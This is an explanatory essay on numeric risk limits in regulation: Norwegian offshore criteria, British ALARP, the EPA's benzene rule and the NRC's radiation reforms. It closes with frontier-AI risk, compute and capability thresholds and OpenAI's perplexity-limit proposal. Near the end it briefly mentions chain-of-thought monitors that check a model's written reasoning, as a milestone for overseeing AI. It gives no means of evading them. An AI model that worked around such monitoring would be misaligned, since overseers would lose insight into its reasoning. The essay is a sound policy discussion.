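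The regulator had set one limit itself, and that limit did influence designs. It applies to a platform's main safety functions, such as its load-bearing structure and escape routes, and is based on a probability of 10⁻⁴ per year. Abrahamsen and colleagues explain that engineering contractors are often under pressure to save money during construction at the expense of later operation, and that the results of risk analyses often arrive after the important decisions have been made. Safety engineers therefore argued early for a robust design, warning that the explosion analysis might otherwise come out above 10⁻⁴. A firm limit is meant to work the same way in the waiver example, where the company pays for safety early because it expects the limit to be enforced later. Even this limit left room for dispute, because the safety functions were not defined unambiguously.

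Abrahamsen and colleagues argued that a regulator setting the limits would face a similar problem to the companies, because it could not foresee all the consequences of an ambitious number and would have to choose a fairly weak one. They did not conclude that the regulator should set strict limits for everything. From a practical point of view, they were most interested in improving the existing system, for instance by requiring companies to justify their limits.

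Vinnem disagreed in a 2021 report, which Havtil notes was written on Vinnem's own initiative to supplement the commissioned review. The report advised against dropping the limits, although Vinnem had supported dropping them in 2005. According to Vinnem, the earlier proposal had suited an industry with a few large operators that were willing to pay extra for safety. A tax scheme introduced in 2005 then attracted many smaller companies, and after oil prices collapsed in 2014, all the operators concentrated on cutting costs. Vinnem saw "good enough" replacing continuous improvement. By 2006, some companies were already practising "negative ALARP". They used cost-benefit analysis to justify not adopting measures that were already accepted practice, although the purpose of the ALARP duty is to find further improvements.

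Vinnem expected that without limits, the regulator would have to judge more cases individually, and companies would find it easier to manipulate the arguments for the design they preferred. A few past decisions had probably been made for economic reasons and presented as decisions about risk. Vinnem wanted the regulator to specify how strict the companies' limits must be, either as a number or by reference to accident statistics. It could enforce this when operators submitted their development plans, the only documents in a project that the authorities formally approve. But the regulator would have to become more active. In two projects that Vinnem had studied earlier, it commented only very briefly on the plans and mentioned none of the uncertainties in the chosen designs.

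The regulator then commissioned a comparison of its four possible approaches. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier* ("Risk acceptance criteria"), found that none was clearly better than the others. They thought stricter limits could encourage improvement, but could also lead to a "game" about numbers and hold back the best companies by directing their money to whatever the limits covered. The choice depended partly on whether the parties trusted each other to pursue safety. If they did, strict limits would be an unnecessary restriction; otherwise, strict limits might suit them better. They also noted that companies would probably prefer the approach with no required limits, because it gave them the most freedom. The ratings in the comparison are expert judgements, not measurements of results, and three of the four authors had worked on the 2020 review.

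Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* still requires operators to set their own limits and was last amended on 1 January 2018. Havtil described the 2023 comparison as part of the basis for its further work on the subject. On 25 June 2026, it opened a consultation, *Høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026) ("Consultation on changes to the health, safety and environment regulations for petroleum activities"). The proposed amendments to the regulations that contain section 9 begin at section 17, on risk analysis, and leave section 9 unchanged.

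Offshore work became much safer despite the weak limits. Vinnem attributes part of the protection to the regulator's own limit and to technical requirements that no risk analysis can override. For example, every installation under the petroleum rules must have free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and a firefighting water system of a prescribed size. Hopkins recommends rules of this kind. The companies' limits seem to have contributed little, and they took up time that analysts could have spent finding improvements.

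### When a number withstands pressure

A number is more likely to withstand pressure if the body that sets it does not pay for compliance. The Norwegian operators had no reason to choose a limit that would constrain them, and the limit that did influence designs came from the regulator. A public authority can be captured too, as Stigler's work on truck weight limits suggests. It helps if the authority chooses the number before it knows which companies will gain or lose, and publishes its reasons.

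The company should not control the estimate either. Britain's official calculations and the Netherlands' prescribed method make it harder for a company to choose convenient assumptions, but they depend on officials who understand the technology. The FAA had the legal power to reject Boeing's classification of MCAS but didn't know enough to do so. A regulator that must rely on a company's engineers can at least decide which assumptions it will check itself, starting with any that would move a failure into a less strict category.

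How the limit is changed also matters. If officials can relax it while a company's application is pending, they can in effect grant that company a waiver. A limit that is never revised may end up ten times higher than the actual risk, as in Norway. A regulator could avoid both problems by reviewing the limit at fixed intervals and applying any relaxation only to later applications. Vinnem's idea of linking limits to accident statistics would make some revisions automatic, but two fatal accidents in 20 years are too few to show whether the risk has changed from one year to the next. The link would have to use long periods or records of less serious incidents.

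If only companies can challenge a decision in court, a regulator risks a lawsuit for being too strict but not for being too lenient. The US Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and lets them sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it fails to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion. A fixed limit can create such a duty, whereas an instruction to weigh costs and benefits leaves citizens less to enforce. To enforce a risk limit, neighbours would also need to see the company's calculation, since they cannot measure the risk themselves.

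A legislature can override even a rule that citizens can enforce in court. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. A law student and others had sued under the Endangered Species Act, which made no exception for money already spent. The agency building the dam could not waive the law, and a committee that Congress had created to consider exemptions refused to grant one. In 1979, Congress exempted the dam through a clause in a spending bill.

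## Can a fixed limit be combined with a comparison of options?

There is also a moral argument for a fixed limit. As Fischhoff warned, the option with the best total may put a high risk on a few people. Defenders of a limit on individual risk hold that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk for other people's benefit, however large the benefit. They can still want officials to compare options below the limit, and several regulators have built schemes that combine a limit with such a comparison.

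### A right to protection

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, distinguishes three kinds of criteria. An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice this usually means a maximum individual risk, and an activity whose risk cannot be reduced below that limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology-based criterion requires the best control measures in current use.

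HSE thought that equity-based, utility-based and technology-based criteria each had drawbacks if used alone. Equity-based criteria can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based criteria don't account for who bears the risk, and technology-based criteria don't account for whether a measure is worth its cost. HSE's scheme draws on all three.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) to explain why the size of the benefit should not matter. An accident has trapped Jones in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Most people think the rescuers should do so however many viewers there are. Scanlon's explanation is that people may object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, and no single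 viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

Two differences weaken the argument from Jones to a risk limit. Jones is certain to suffer, whereas people routinely accept small risks of death for small benefits, such as when they drive to a football match. The viewers also lose only some entertainment, whereas a plant might make a medicine that patients would die without. Each of those patients would have at least as strong a complaint as the plant's neighbours. The argument for ignoring the size of the benefit is therefore most convincing when the benefit is many small gains, such as slightly cheaper electricity.

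A limit on individual risk can also increase total deaths. Suppose a repair in a radioactive area would give one worker 8 rem, and the legal limit is 5 rem a year. The company splits the job between two workers, who receive 4.5 rem each because both have to walk in and out. According to a coefficient in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The highest individual risk falls from 0.4% to about 0.23%, but the expected number of deaths rises from 0.004 to 0.0045.

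Someone who cares about equity may think this cost is fair. But the limit does not cap the cost of meeting it. The limit also does not depend on how many people bear the risk, so HSE added a figure for large accidents. It proposed that an accident that could kill 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

### Britain's three regions

The British scheme began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the government publish its thinking on tolerable risk, and HSE did so in 1988 in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries. The scheme uses two figures for individual risk to divide risks into three regions.

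| Region | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth |
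| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk there, and adopt any further measure that is reasonably practicable |

An inspector first determines which region the risk falls in. In the middle region, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE calls such a risk tolerable rather than acceptable because people put up with it for the benefits and expect the operator to keep reducing it. The upper figure for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers because the risk is imposed on the public in the wider interest of society.

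Suppose 2,000 people live near a chemical plant, each with a risk of death from it of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which is in the middle region. An automatic shut-off valve would halve the risk, preventing 2,000 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.05 deaths a year, or one death over the plant's remaining 20 years. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. This figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and does not price any particular person's life. If we ignore injuries and don't discount future benefits, the valve is worth about £1 million.

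In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would buy the valve only if it cost less than its £1 million benefit. Under the ALARP duty, the operator first multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. The Sizewell evidence behind the factor of 10 for high risks also suggested a factor of about 2 where the risk to the public is low, so the operator would have to spend up to £10 million if the risk were high and up to £2 million if it were low. A valve that cost £4 million would be compulsory at a factor of 5 but not at a factor of 3, so the inspector's choice of factor can decide whether the operator must buy it. The factor makes the duty stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits, but the operator still has to compare options.

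Costs no longer matter above the upper figure. Suppose a family of four lives alone beside another plant, with a risk of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ each. Reducing this to 10⁻⁴ would prevent 4 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00008 deaths a year, or 0.0016 over 20 years. That is worth £1,600, or £16,000 with a factor of 10. If the limit is strict, the operator must make the improvement even if it costs £5 million, which is more than £3 billion per death prevented. The same money could save several lives elsewhere. In practice the operator would probably offer to buy the house, which a calculation covering only equipment would leave out.

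The scheme can be read as a disproportion factor that rises with the risk and becomes infinite at the upper figure. People who care about equity can support a rising factor, since it gives extra weight to those who already bear the most risk. The sudden jump from 10 to infinity is harder to justify. HSE softens it by describing the figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and says that the limits rarely constrain decisions in practice. One reason is that an activity with such a high individual risk usually also causes wider public concern, which often determines the decision before the limit matters.

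### How a court made the EPA choose an acceptable level

A lawsuit led the United States to a similar scheme for toxic air pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This standard was hard to apply to substances that cause cancer, because scientists could not identify a dose with no risk. For vinyl chloride, which factories use to make plastic, the EPA based its limit on what the best available technology could achieve. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the law required zero emissions.

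A federal appeals court rejected both positions in 1987. It held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and pointed to the risks people run when they drive or breathe city air. But the EPA first had to decide what risk was acceptable by looking only at health. Only then could it consider cost and technical feasibility, in deciding how much further to go to provide an ample margin of safety. Fischhoff notes that this procedure conflicted with a presidential order of the time, which required agencies to compare the overall costs and benefits of major regulations.

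The court had in effect ordered the EPA to do what the decision theorists said was impossible. In its 1988 survey, the EPA found no level that suited every case. As Fischhoff quotes it, the agency called acceptability "a relative concept" and listed considerations that might matter, such as how certain and reversible the harm is, whether people bear the risk voluntarily and whether anyone compensates them. The list ended with the advantages of the activity and the risks and advantages of any alternatives. The EPA asked for comments on four possible approaches, ranging from judging each case separately to a strict limit of one in a million.

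In a September 1989 rule on benzene, the US Environmental Protection Agency chose a two-step compromise. First, it would generally presume a risk acceptable if the most exposed person's chance of getting cancer was no higher than about 1 in 10,000, assuming that person breathed the highest concentration for 70 years. Second, it would try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

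Suppose a factory's most exposed neighbour has a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000. An $8 million filter would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. A better filter would reduce it to 2 in 100,000 for another $2 million, and a complete redesign would reduce it to one in a million for another $40 million. The EPA would normally require the first filter whatever it cost. It could then require the better filter but reject the redesign as too expensive.

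"Presumptive" means that the EPA can depart from the figure but must give reasons. It may accept a somewhat higher risk if its estimate is deliberately pessimistic and few people live nearby, or reject a lower one if the pollutant affects many people or causes other illnesses. The figure is easy to confuse with the British upper figure of 1 in 10,000 per year, but the EPA's is a lifetime risk, equal to about 1 in 700,000 per year, which makes it 70 times as strict. It also counts cases of cancer caused by pollution, while the British figure counts deaths.

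Congress reorganised the law in 1990. The EPA now sets limits for each industry based on what its best-performing plants achieve, then reviews the remaining risk some years later. If the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still one in a million or more, the EPA has to consider whether to go further. The Act expressly preserves the benzene rule's approach for this review. Environmental groups argued that the EPA then had to bring every such risk below one in a million. The same appeals court disagreed in 2008, so the figure triggers a review but is not a limit.

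The Act also lets the President exempt a plant for two years at a time on grounds of national security, if the necessary technology is not available. In 2025, President Trump exempted a number of chemical plants and companies that sterilise medical equipment. These exemptions do not depend on the two-step comparison, so a company that expects to lose the argument over its risk can still ask the President for one.

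### Safety goals for nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numeric safety goals in 1986 but did not make them binding. For the average person living within a mile of a nuclear power plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. For the average person living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans then had a yearly chance of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident, so the first goal works out to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

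The goals also include a comparison of options, since the NRC wanted the risks to society from nuclear power to be comparable to or lower than those of other viable ways of generating electricity. A regulator that took this comparison seriously would need to know how many people coal and gas plants kill.

Because these are goals and not limits, a plant that misses one does not lose its licence, and a badly chosen number does less damage. But people near a particular plant cannot rely on the goals for protection. The goals also do little for equity, because they apply to average risk, which can be low even when the risk to the person living closest to the fence is high.

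### Fixed limits as a way to loosen regulation

The NRC has long used a combined scheme for everyday radiation protection. Workers may receive no more than 5 rem a year and members of the public no more than 0.1 rem. Below these limits, hospitals, power plants and other licence holders must still keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle that closely resembles ALARP. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, in which the chance of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. Under this model, reducing a dose that is already legal still does some good.

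On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order claimed that the existing approach lacked a sound scientific basis and required plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels. Earlier supporters of fixed limits wanted to stop companies from arguing their way out of safety measures, but here a fixed limit would free companies from the duty to reduce exposure further once they met it.

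In its proposal, published in July 2026, the NRC declined to rely on determinate limits alone. Such limits already exist for injuries like radiation burns, which occur only above a certain dose, so a limit below that dose prevents them. The NRC found no scientific agreement that such a dose exists for cancer. According to a 2020 analysis it cited, that dose, if it exists, would be no higher than 1 rem. A limit meant to ensure complete safety from cancer would therefore have to be much stricter than the current worker limit of 5 rem a year, which is the opposite of what supporters of the order wanted.

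That reasoning does not rule out every fixed limit. A regulator can also choose a number because it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the NRC set its 1991 worker limit partly on that basis. It chose a limit at which the risk of fatal cancer was roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. The NRC could in principle have kept that limit and dropped every requirement that applies below it.

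The NRC proposed a middle option that would keep the dose limits but replace the term ALARA in the regulations with a "graded approach", in which particular duties start at particular doses. Some of these duties already exist. For example, workers who expect to receive more than 0.1 rem a year need radiation training, and employers must monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. For further measures, the NRC suggests in planned guidance that a licence holder compare the cost with $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

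At $5,200 per person-rem, shielding that costs $20,000 and would avoid 3 person-rem has a benefit of $15,600, so the company could leave it out. With the coefficient of 5 in 10,000 per rem, that rate is equivalent to about $10 million per cancer death prevented. The test has no disproportion factor, unlike the British one. The $5,200 figure is a fixed number for comparing options, of the kind that Keeney suggested in 1974. The order called for determinate limits, but much of what the NRC proposed is a more precise comparison.

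The NRC complains that under ALARA nobody could tell when they had done enough. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC reports that companies differ widely in what they spend to avoid a dose and generally spend far more than $5,200 per person-rem. The American Nuclear Society, quoted by Zhang, says that companies often minimise doses instead of weighing them against costs.

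Eleven state attorneys general opposed the change in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). They pointed out that the NRC offered no data on ALARA violations or their costs, and that differences in what companies choose to spend do not show that the principle is at fault. They also argued that the subjectivity will return, because the new duties depend on doses that licence holders estimate for themselves. They quoted an association of state radiation regulators, which asked why clearer guidance would not be enough. Former EPA officials called the changes deeply flawed in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), and asked the NRC to redo or abandon them.

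Neither side has measured the effect that matters most to it. The NRC expects industry to save about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for a change that affects more than 16,000 licence holders. That estimate excludes benefits the NRC could not quantify, such as faster development of new reactors. The attorneys general expect workers' doses to rise but do not estimate by how much. Companies may keep their present programmes, which the NRC regards as sufficient.

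The same limit may nevertheless protect people less if the duty to keep doses below it weakens. In 1991 the NRC kept the worker limit at 5 rem a year, although the International Commission on Radiological Protection was recommending an average of 2. Receiving 5 rem every year would add 0.25 percentage points a year to a worker's chance of fatal cancer, two and a half times Britain's upper figure for workers. A regulator can more easily accept such a limit if another duty normally keeps doses far below it.

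The NRC would also loosen some of its limits. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their average over several years stayed within bounds, and licence holders could apply for higher limits for the public in particular cases. The ceiling on radioactive air emissions for most licence holders would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem). The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the new ceiling would add 8.7 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at the present one.

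Both figures are above the 1 in 10,000 that the EPA presumes acceptable. In 1996 the EPA nevertheless accepted the 10-millirem ceiling as providing an ample margin of safety, partly because it understood that actual emissions would not exceed it. Studies covering 412 facilities had found that most caused doses below 1 millirem and none above 10. The NRC argues that the new ceiling is also safe enough, since about 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway and natural radiation alone carries a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. The State Attorneys General reply that on this reasoning any added risk below 1 in 100 would seem to count as safe enough. They also say that the EPA has to make its own decision by rule before the change can take effect.

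Public comment closed on 31 August 2026, and the executive order called for final rules by November. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA in 2025 without asking for public comment.

### What is left to dispute

Combining a limit with a comparison answers much of the decision theorists' objection. In the two-plant example, the ALARP duty would require the cheap repair. A British official could also approve the safer replacement, because the risks from the old plant (8 × 10⁻⁵) and the new one (2 × 10⁻⁵) are both below Britain's upper figure for the public. The binding Dutch limit, however, would forbid the replacement.

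The British scheme manages this because its upper limit is high, but a high limit protects few people. If HSE lowered the limit to 10⁻⁵, more people would have a guarantee, but it would also block the best option more often. A regulator cannot fully satisfy both sides, because equity in the strict sense means refusing some options whatever their benefits, and opponents of fixed limits object to that refusal.

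If the upper limit is presumptive, as the EPA's was, officials can make exceptions, which reduces the harm when the limit is wrong. But this also weakens the guarantee to the most exposed person and gives companies something to bargain over, as in the waiver example. A regulator could limit these problems by publishing in advance which reasons justify an exception. One suitable reason is that the official estimate is too pessimistic, because outsiders can check that. The expense of compliance would not be a suitable reason, because nearly every company can cite it.

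The lower figure can also cause worthwhile safety measures to be missed. Under the NRC's proposed guidance, a licence holder need not analyse any public dose below 25 millirem a year. Suppose a plant gives 1,000 neighbours 20 millirem each, or 20 person-rem a year in total, and a filter costing $30,000 a year would halve the dose. Avoiding 10 person-rem is worth $52,000 at the NRC's own rate, more than the filter costs, but the licence holder would not have to do the analysis that shows this. British law avoids the problem, at least in principle, because its duty to reduce risk also applies below the lower figure.

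People can also dispute which risks to count. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how British industry uses the figures. An operator who assesses each unit on a site separately can miss an unacceptable total. If three units each expose the same neighbour to a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, each one is in the tolerable region, but their combined risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ is unacceptable.

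Such disputes affect the outcome of fewer cases than they would under a single limit, because the middle region is wide. For risks to the public in Britain, its upper bound is 100 times its lower bound. Suppose analysts estimate a plant's risk at 10⁻⁵ per year but could be wrong by a factor of five either way. The true risk is then between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is entirely within the middle region. Under a single limit of 10⁻⁵, whether the plant could open would depend on which estimate was accepted. The uncertainty still matters when the operator works out what a safety measure is worth, but a cheap and effective measure will be justified under any estimate in that range.

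## Can AI risk be measured well enough for a numeric limit?

Engineers estimating the risk of a new chemical plant can look up how often valves and tanks have failed at thousands of similar plants. AI developers have no such record for the disasters that people fear most from frontier models, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published the first full treatment of whether risk thresholds could still work for frontier AI. They recommended that companies start defining such thresholds but not yet use them to settle any decision.

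They meant decisions such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. In their example, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. Companies were already making such decisions in 2024, but did not appear to have clear limits on how much risk they would accept.

### Five arguments for risk thresholds and four against

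Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm to society directly, whereas a threshold for computation or capability may restrict a harmless model.

A risk threshold can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for different dangers. Without a risk threshold, a company might set its threshold for hacking ability where 50 deaths a year are likely and its threshold for biological knowledge where 5 are likely, without noticing the difference. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this.

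Two of their arguments are about commitment. A company can commission a risk estimate and then ignore it, or see the result and then argue that the risk is acceptable. Both are harder if the company has said in advance what result would make it stop. This is the reasoning behind refusing waivers, and it supports capability thresholds as well as it supports risk thresholds.

Their last argument is that a risk threshold leaves companies free to choose their safety measures. A regulator that prescribed today's methods might lock companies into them just as better ones appeared. But with a threshold, the regulator has to check each company's risk estimate individually and may have to make its own, which cancels much of the work a rule is supposed to save.

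Koessler and colleagues' first objection is that the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents, and nobody has a good understanding of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know from intelligence work how many malicious groups exist and what those groups can do.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law never holds people responsible for everything they help to cause, so a regulator would have to say which effects count. They suggest that the best candidates are single events that cause large-scale harm, with no other company between the developer and the user.

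A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easier to do when the risk is more uncertain. Boeing's classification of MCAS shows how much a company can gain from a convenient assumption. Finally, someone has to decide how much to value future generations, or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

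Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a threshold would trigger further steps rather than impose a limit. The company might have to notify its board or the regulator, who could have a veto, or run more tests. Risk thresholds would mainly be used to set capability thresholds. The company would first choose a level of risk, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, to work out how capable a model could become before the risk was too high. Even then, the company might keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggested was too lax if the abilities in question had substantial benefits, which allows a comparison of options that a fixed limit excludes.

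### What the number would have to cover

A threshold is hard to interpret unless it defines which harms it covers. The US space industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. It later adopted one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If a regulator set a separate limit for each danger from AI, the total permitted risk would rise whenever it added a danger, unless it tightened all the limits.

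The period and area over which harm is counted also matter. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would fit the way companies plan but could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A nuclear regulator can count the people who live within a few miles of a reactor, but the victims of a cyberattack could be anywhere in the world.

Regulators in other industries have mostly copied one another's numbers, which has produced some agreement on individual risk but not on large accidents. In a survey by Ehrhart and others that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators tried a more systematic approach. They calculated how much benefit should accompany each expected death, using aviation as their model and company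 revenue as the measure of benefit. That would work poorly for AI, because an AI company's revenue does not reflect the full value of, for example, a basic scientific discovery that anyone can use.

### How errors multiply

To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate parts of the problem to separate assessors, so that no single assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent.

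But splitting an estimate up doesn't make it precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors give a group a 10% chance of passing each of the five stages, and that each figure could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The estimated chance of a complete attack is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five errors go in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is about 3^√5, or 12. In that case, the risk per attempt could be anywhere from about one in 1.2 million to one in 8,600. This range spans a factor of about 136, so it would not fit within even the British middle region for the public, which spans a factor of 100.

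The stages also depend on one another. Suppose one group in ten has skilled scientists and passes each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other groups always fail. The average chance of passing each stage is 9%, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.81%. The true chance that a group passes both is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%, ten times as high. To avoid this mistake, the second assessor would have to estimate the chance only for groups that had passed the first stage. Aviation has the same problem when two programs fail on the same difficult inputs.

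Experience will not narrow the range quickly. By the rule of three, 30 releases without a catastrophe would show only that the chance per release is probably below 10%, and that bound might not apply to later models, which would differ from those 30.

### Risk estimation in 2026

Two years later, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) went through each stage of ordinary risk management and listed the problems still unresolved for frontier AI. They found no stable scientific consensus, which they attributed to the speed of technical change. They also noted that some of the developers' safety practices don't fit established risk management or may even undermine it. They mention recent attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, but say their use for frontier AI is comparatively limited.

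One problem arises at the first step of a risk assessment, which is normally to state what a system is for and where its boundaries are. An ammonia plant makes ammonia and ends at its fence, but what a frontier model can do depends on its instructions and on the tools and other software people connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues call the available frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A risk estimate leaves out any scenario nobody has listed, so it may be too low by an amount its stated margin of error does not include.

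European regulators have responded by asking for thresholds without insisting on probabilities. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that follows it must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The developer must define these tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may express estimates of probability and severity in numbers or words.

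The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for later changes and for the limits of the developer's tests and safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it can complete 60% of a set of laboratory tasks. If users got earlier models to score up to 15 percentage points higher than they had in the developer's tests, the developer could treat a test result of 45% as reaching the tier.

Koessler and colleagues' reasoning may explain why a regulator would accept tiers described in words. With errors as large as those in the example above, a developer required to give a probability might offer little more than a convenient guess, stated with false precision. The drawback is that each developer proposes its own tiers and its own margin, as Norwegian oil companies did with their risk limits. An official who finds a tier too lax has to argue about whether it is "appropriate", which is open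 to interpretation.

### Compute and capability thresholds

If nobody can estimate the risk well, a regulator can limit something easier to measure. A compute threshold is the simplest choice, because a developer can predict before training starts how much computation a model will need. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Koessler and colleagues support using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve attention, but not as a test of whether a model is safe enough.

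The filter has since become less reliable. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three generations of powerful internal models"), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss some of the most capable models. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a regulator would have to halve the threshold every year to keep catching models with that ability.

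Most developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds instead. These need tests that can distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it. A test on which the newest model gets full marks shows only that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported as its headline finding that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

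### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Two days after METR's report, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to agree on shared limits.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next in some text it had not seen before. Then

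perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N].

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The expression in square brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Here it is ln 4, or about 1.39. A lower loss means better prediction.

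OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its own models for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. These small differences compound with each token, so over 1,000 tokens, a model at 0.70 gives the actual text a probability e¹⁰⁰ times as high as a model at 0.80 does.

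Pachocki suggests that developers commit to stay within a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. After meeting the milestone, developers would set the next limit. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the general approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each step.

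Stanciuc notes that Pachocki's proposal does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear, but Pachocki does not know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A developer therefore cannot work out a perplexity limit from an acceptable level of risk, the way Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds, and could use the limit only as a point at which to stop and assess the model.

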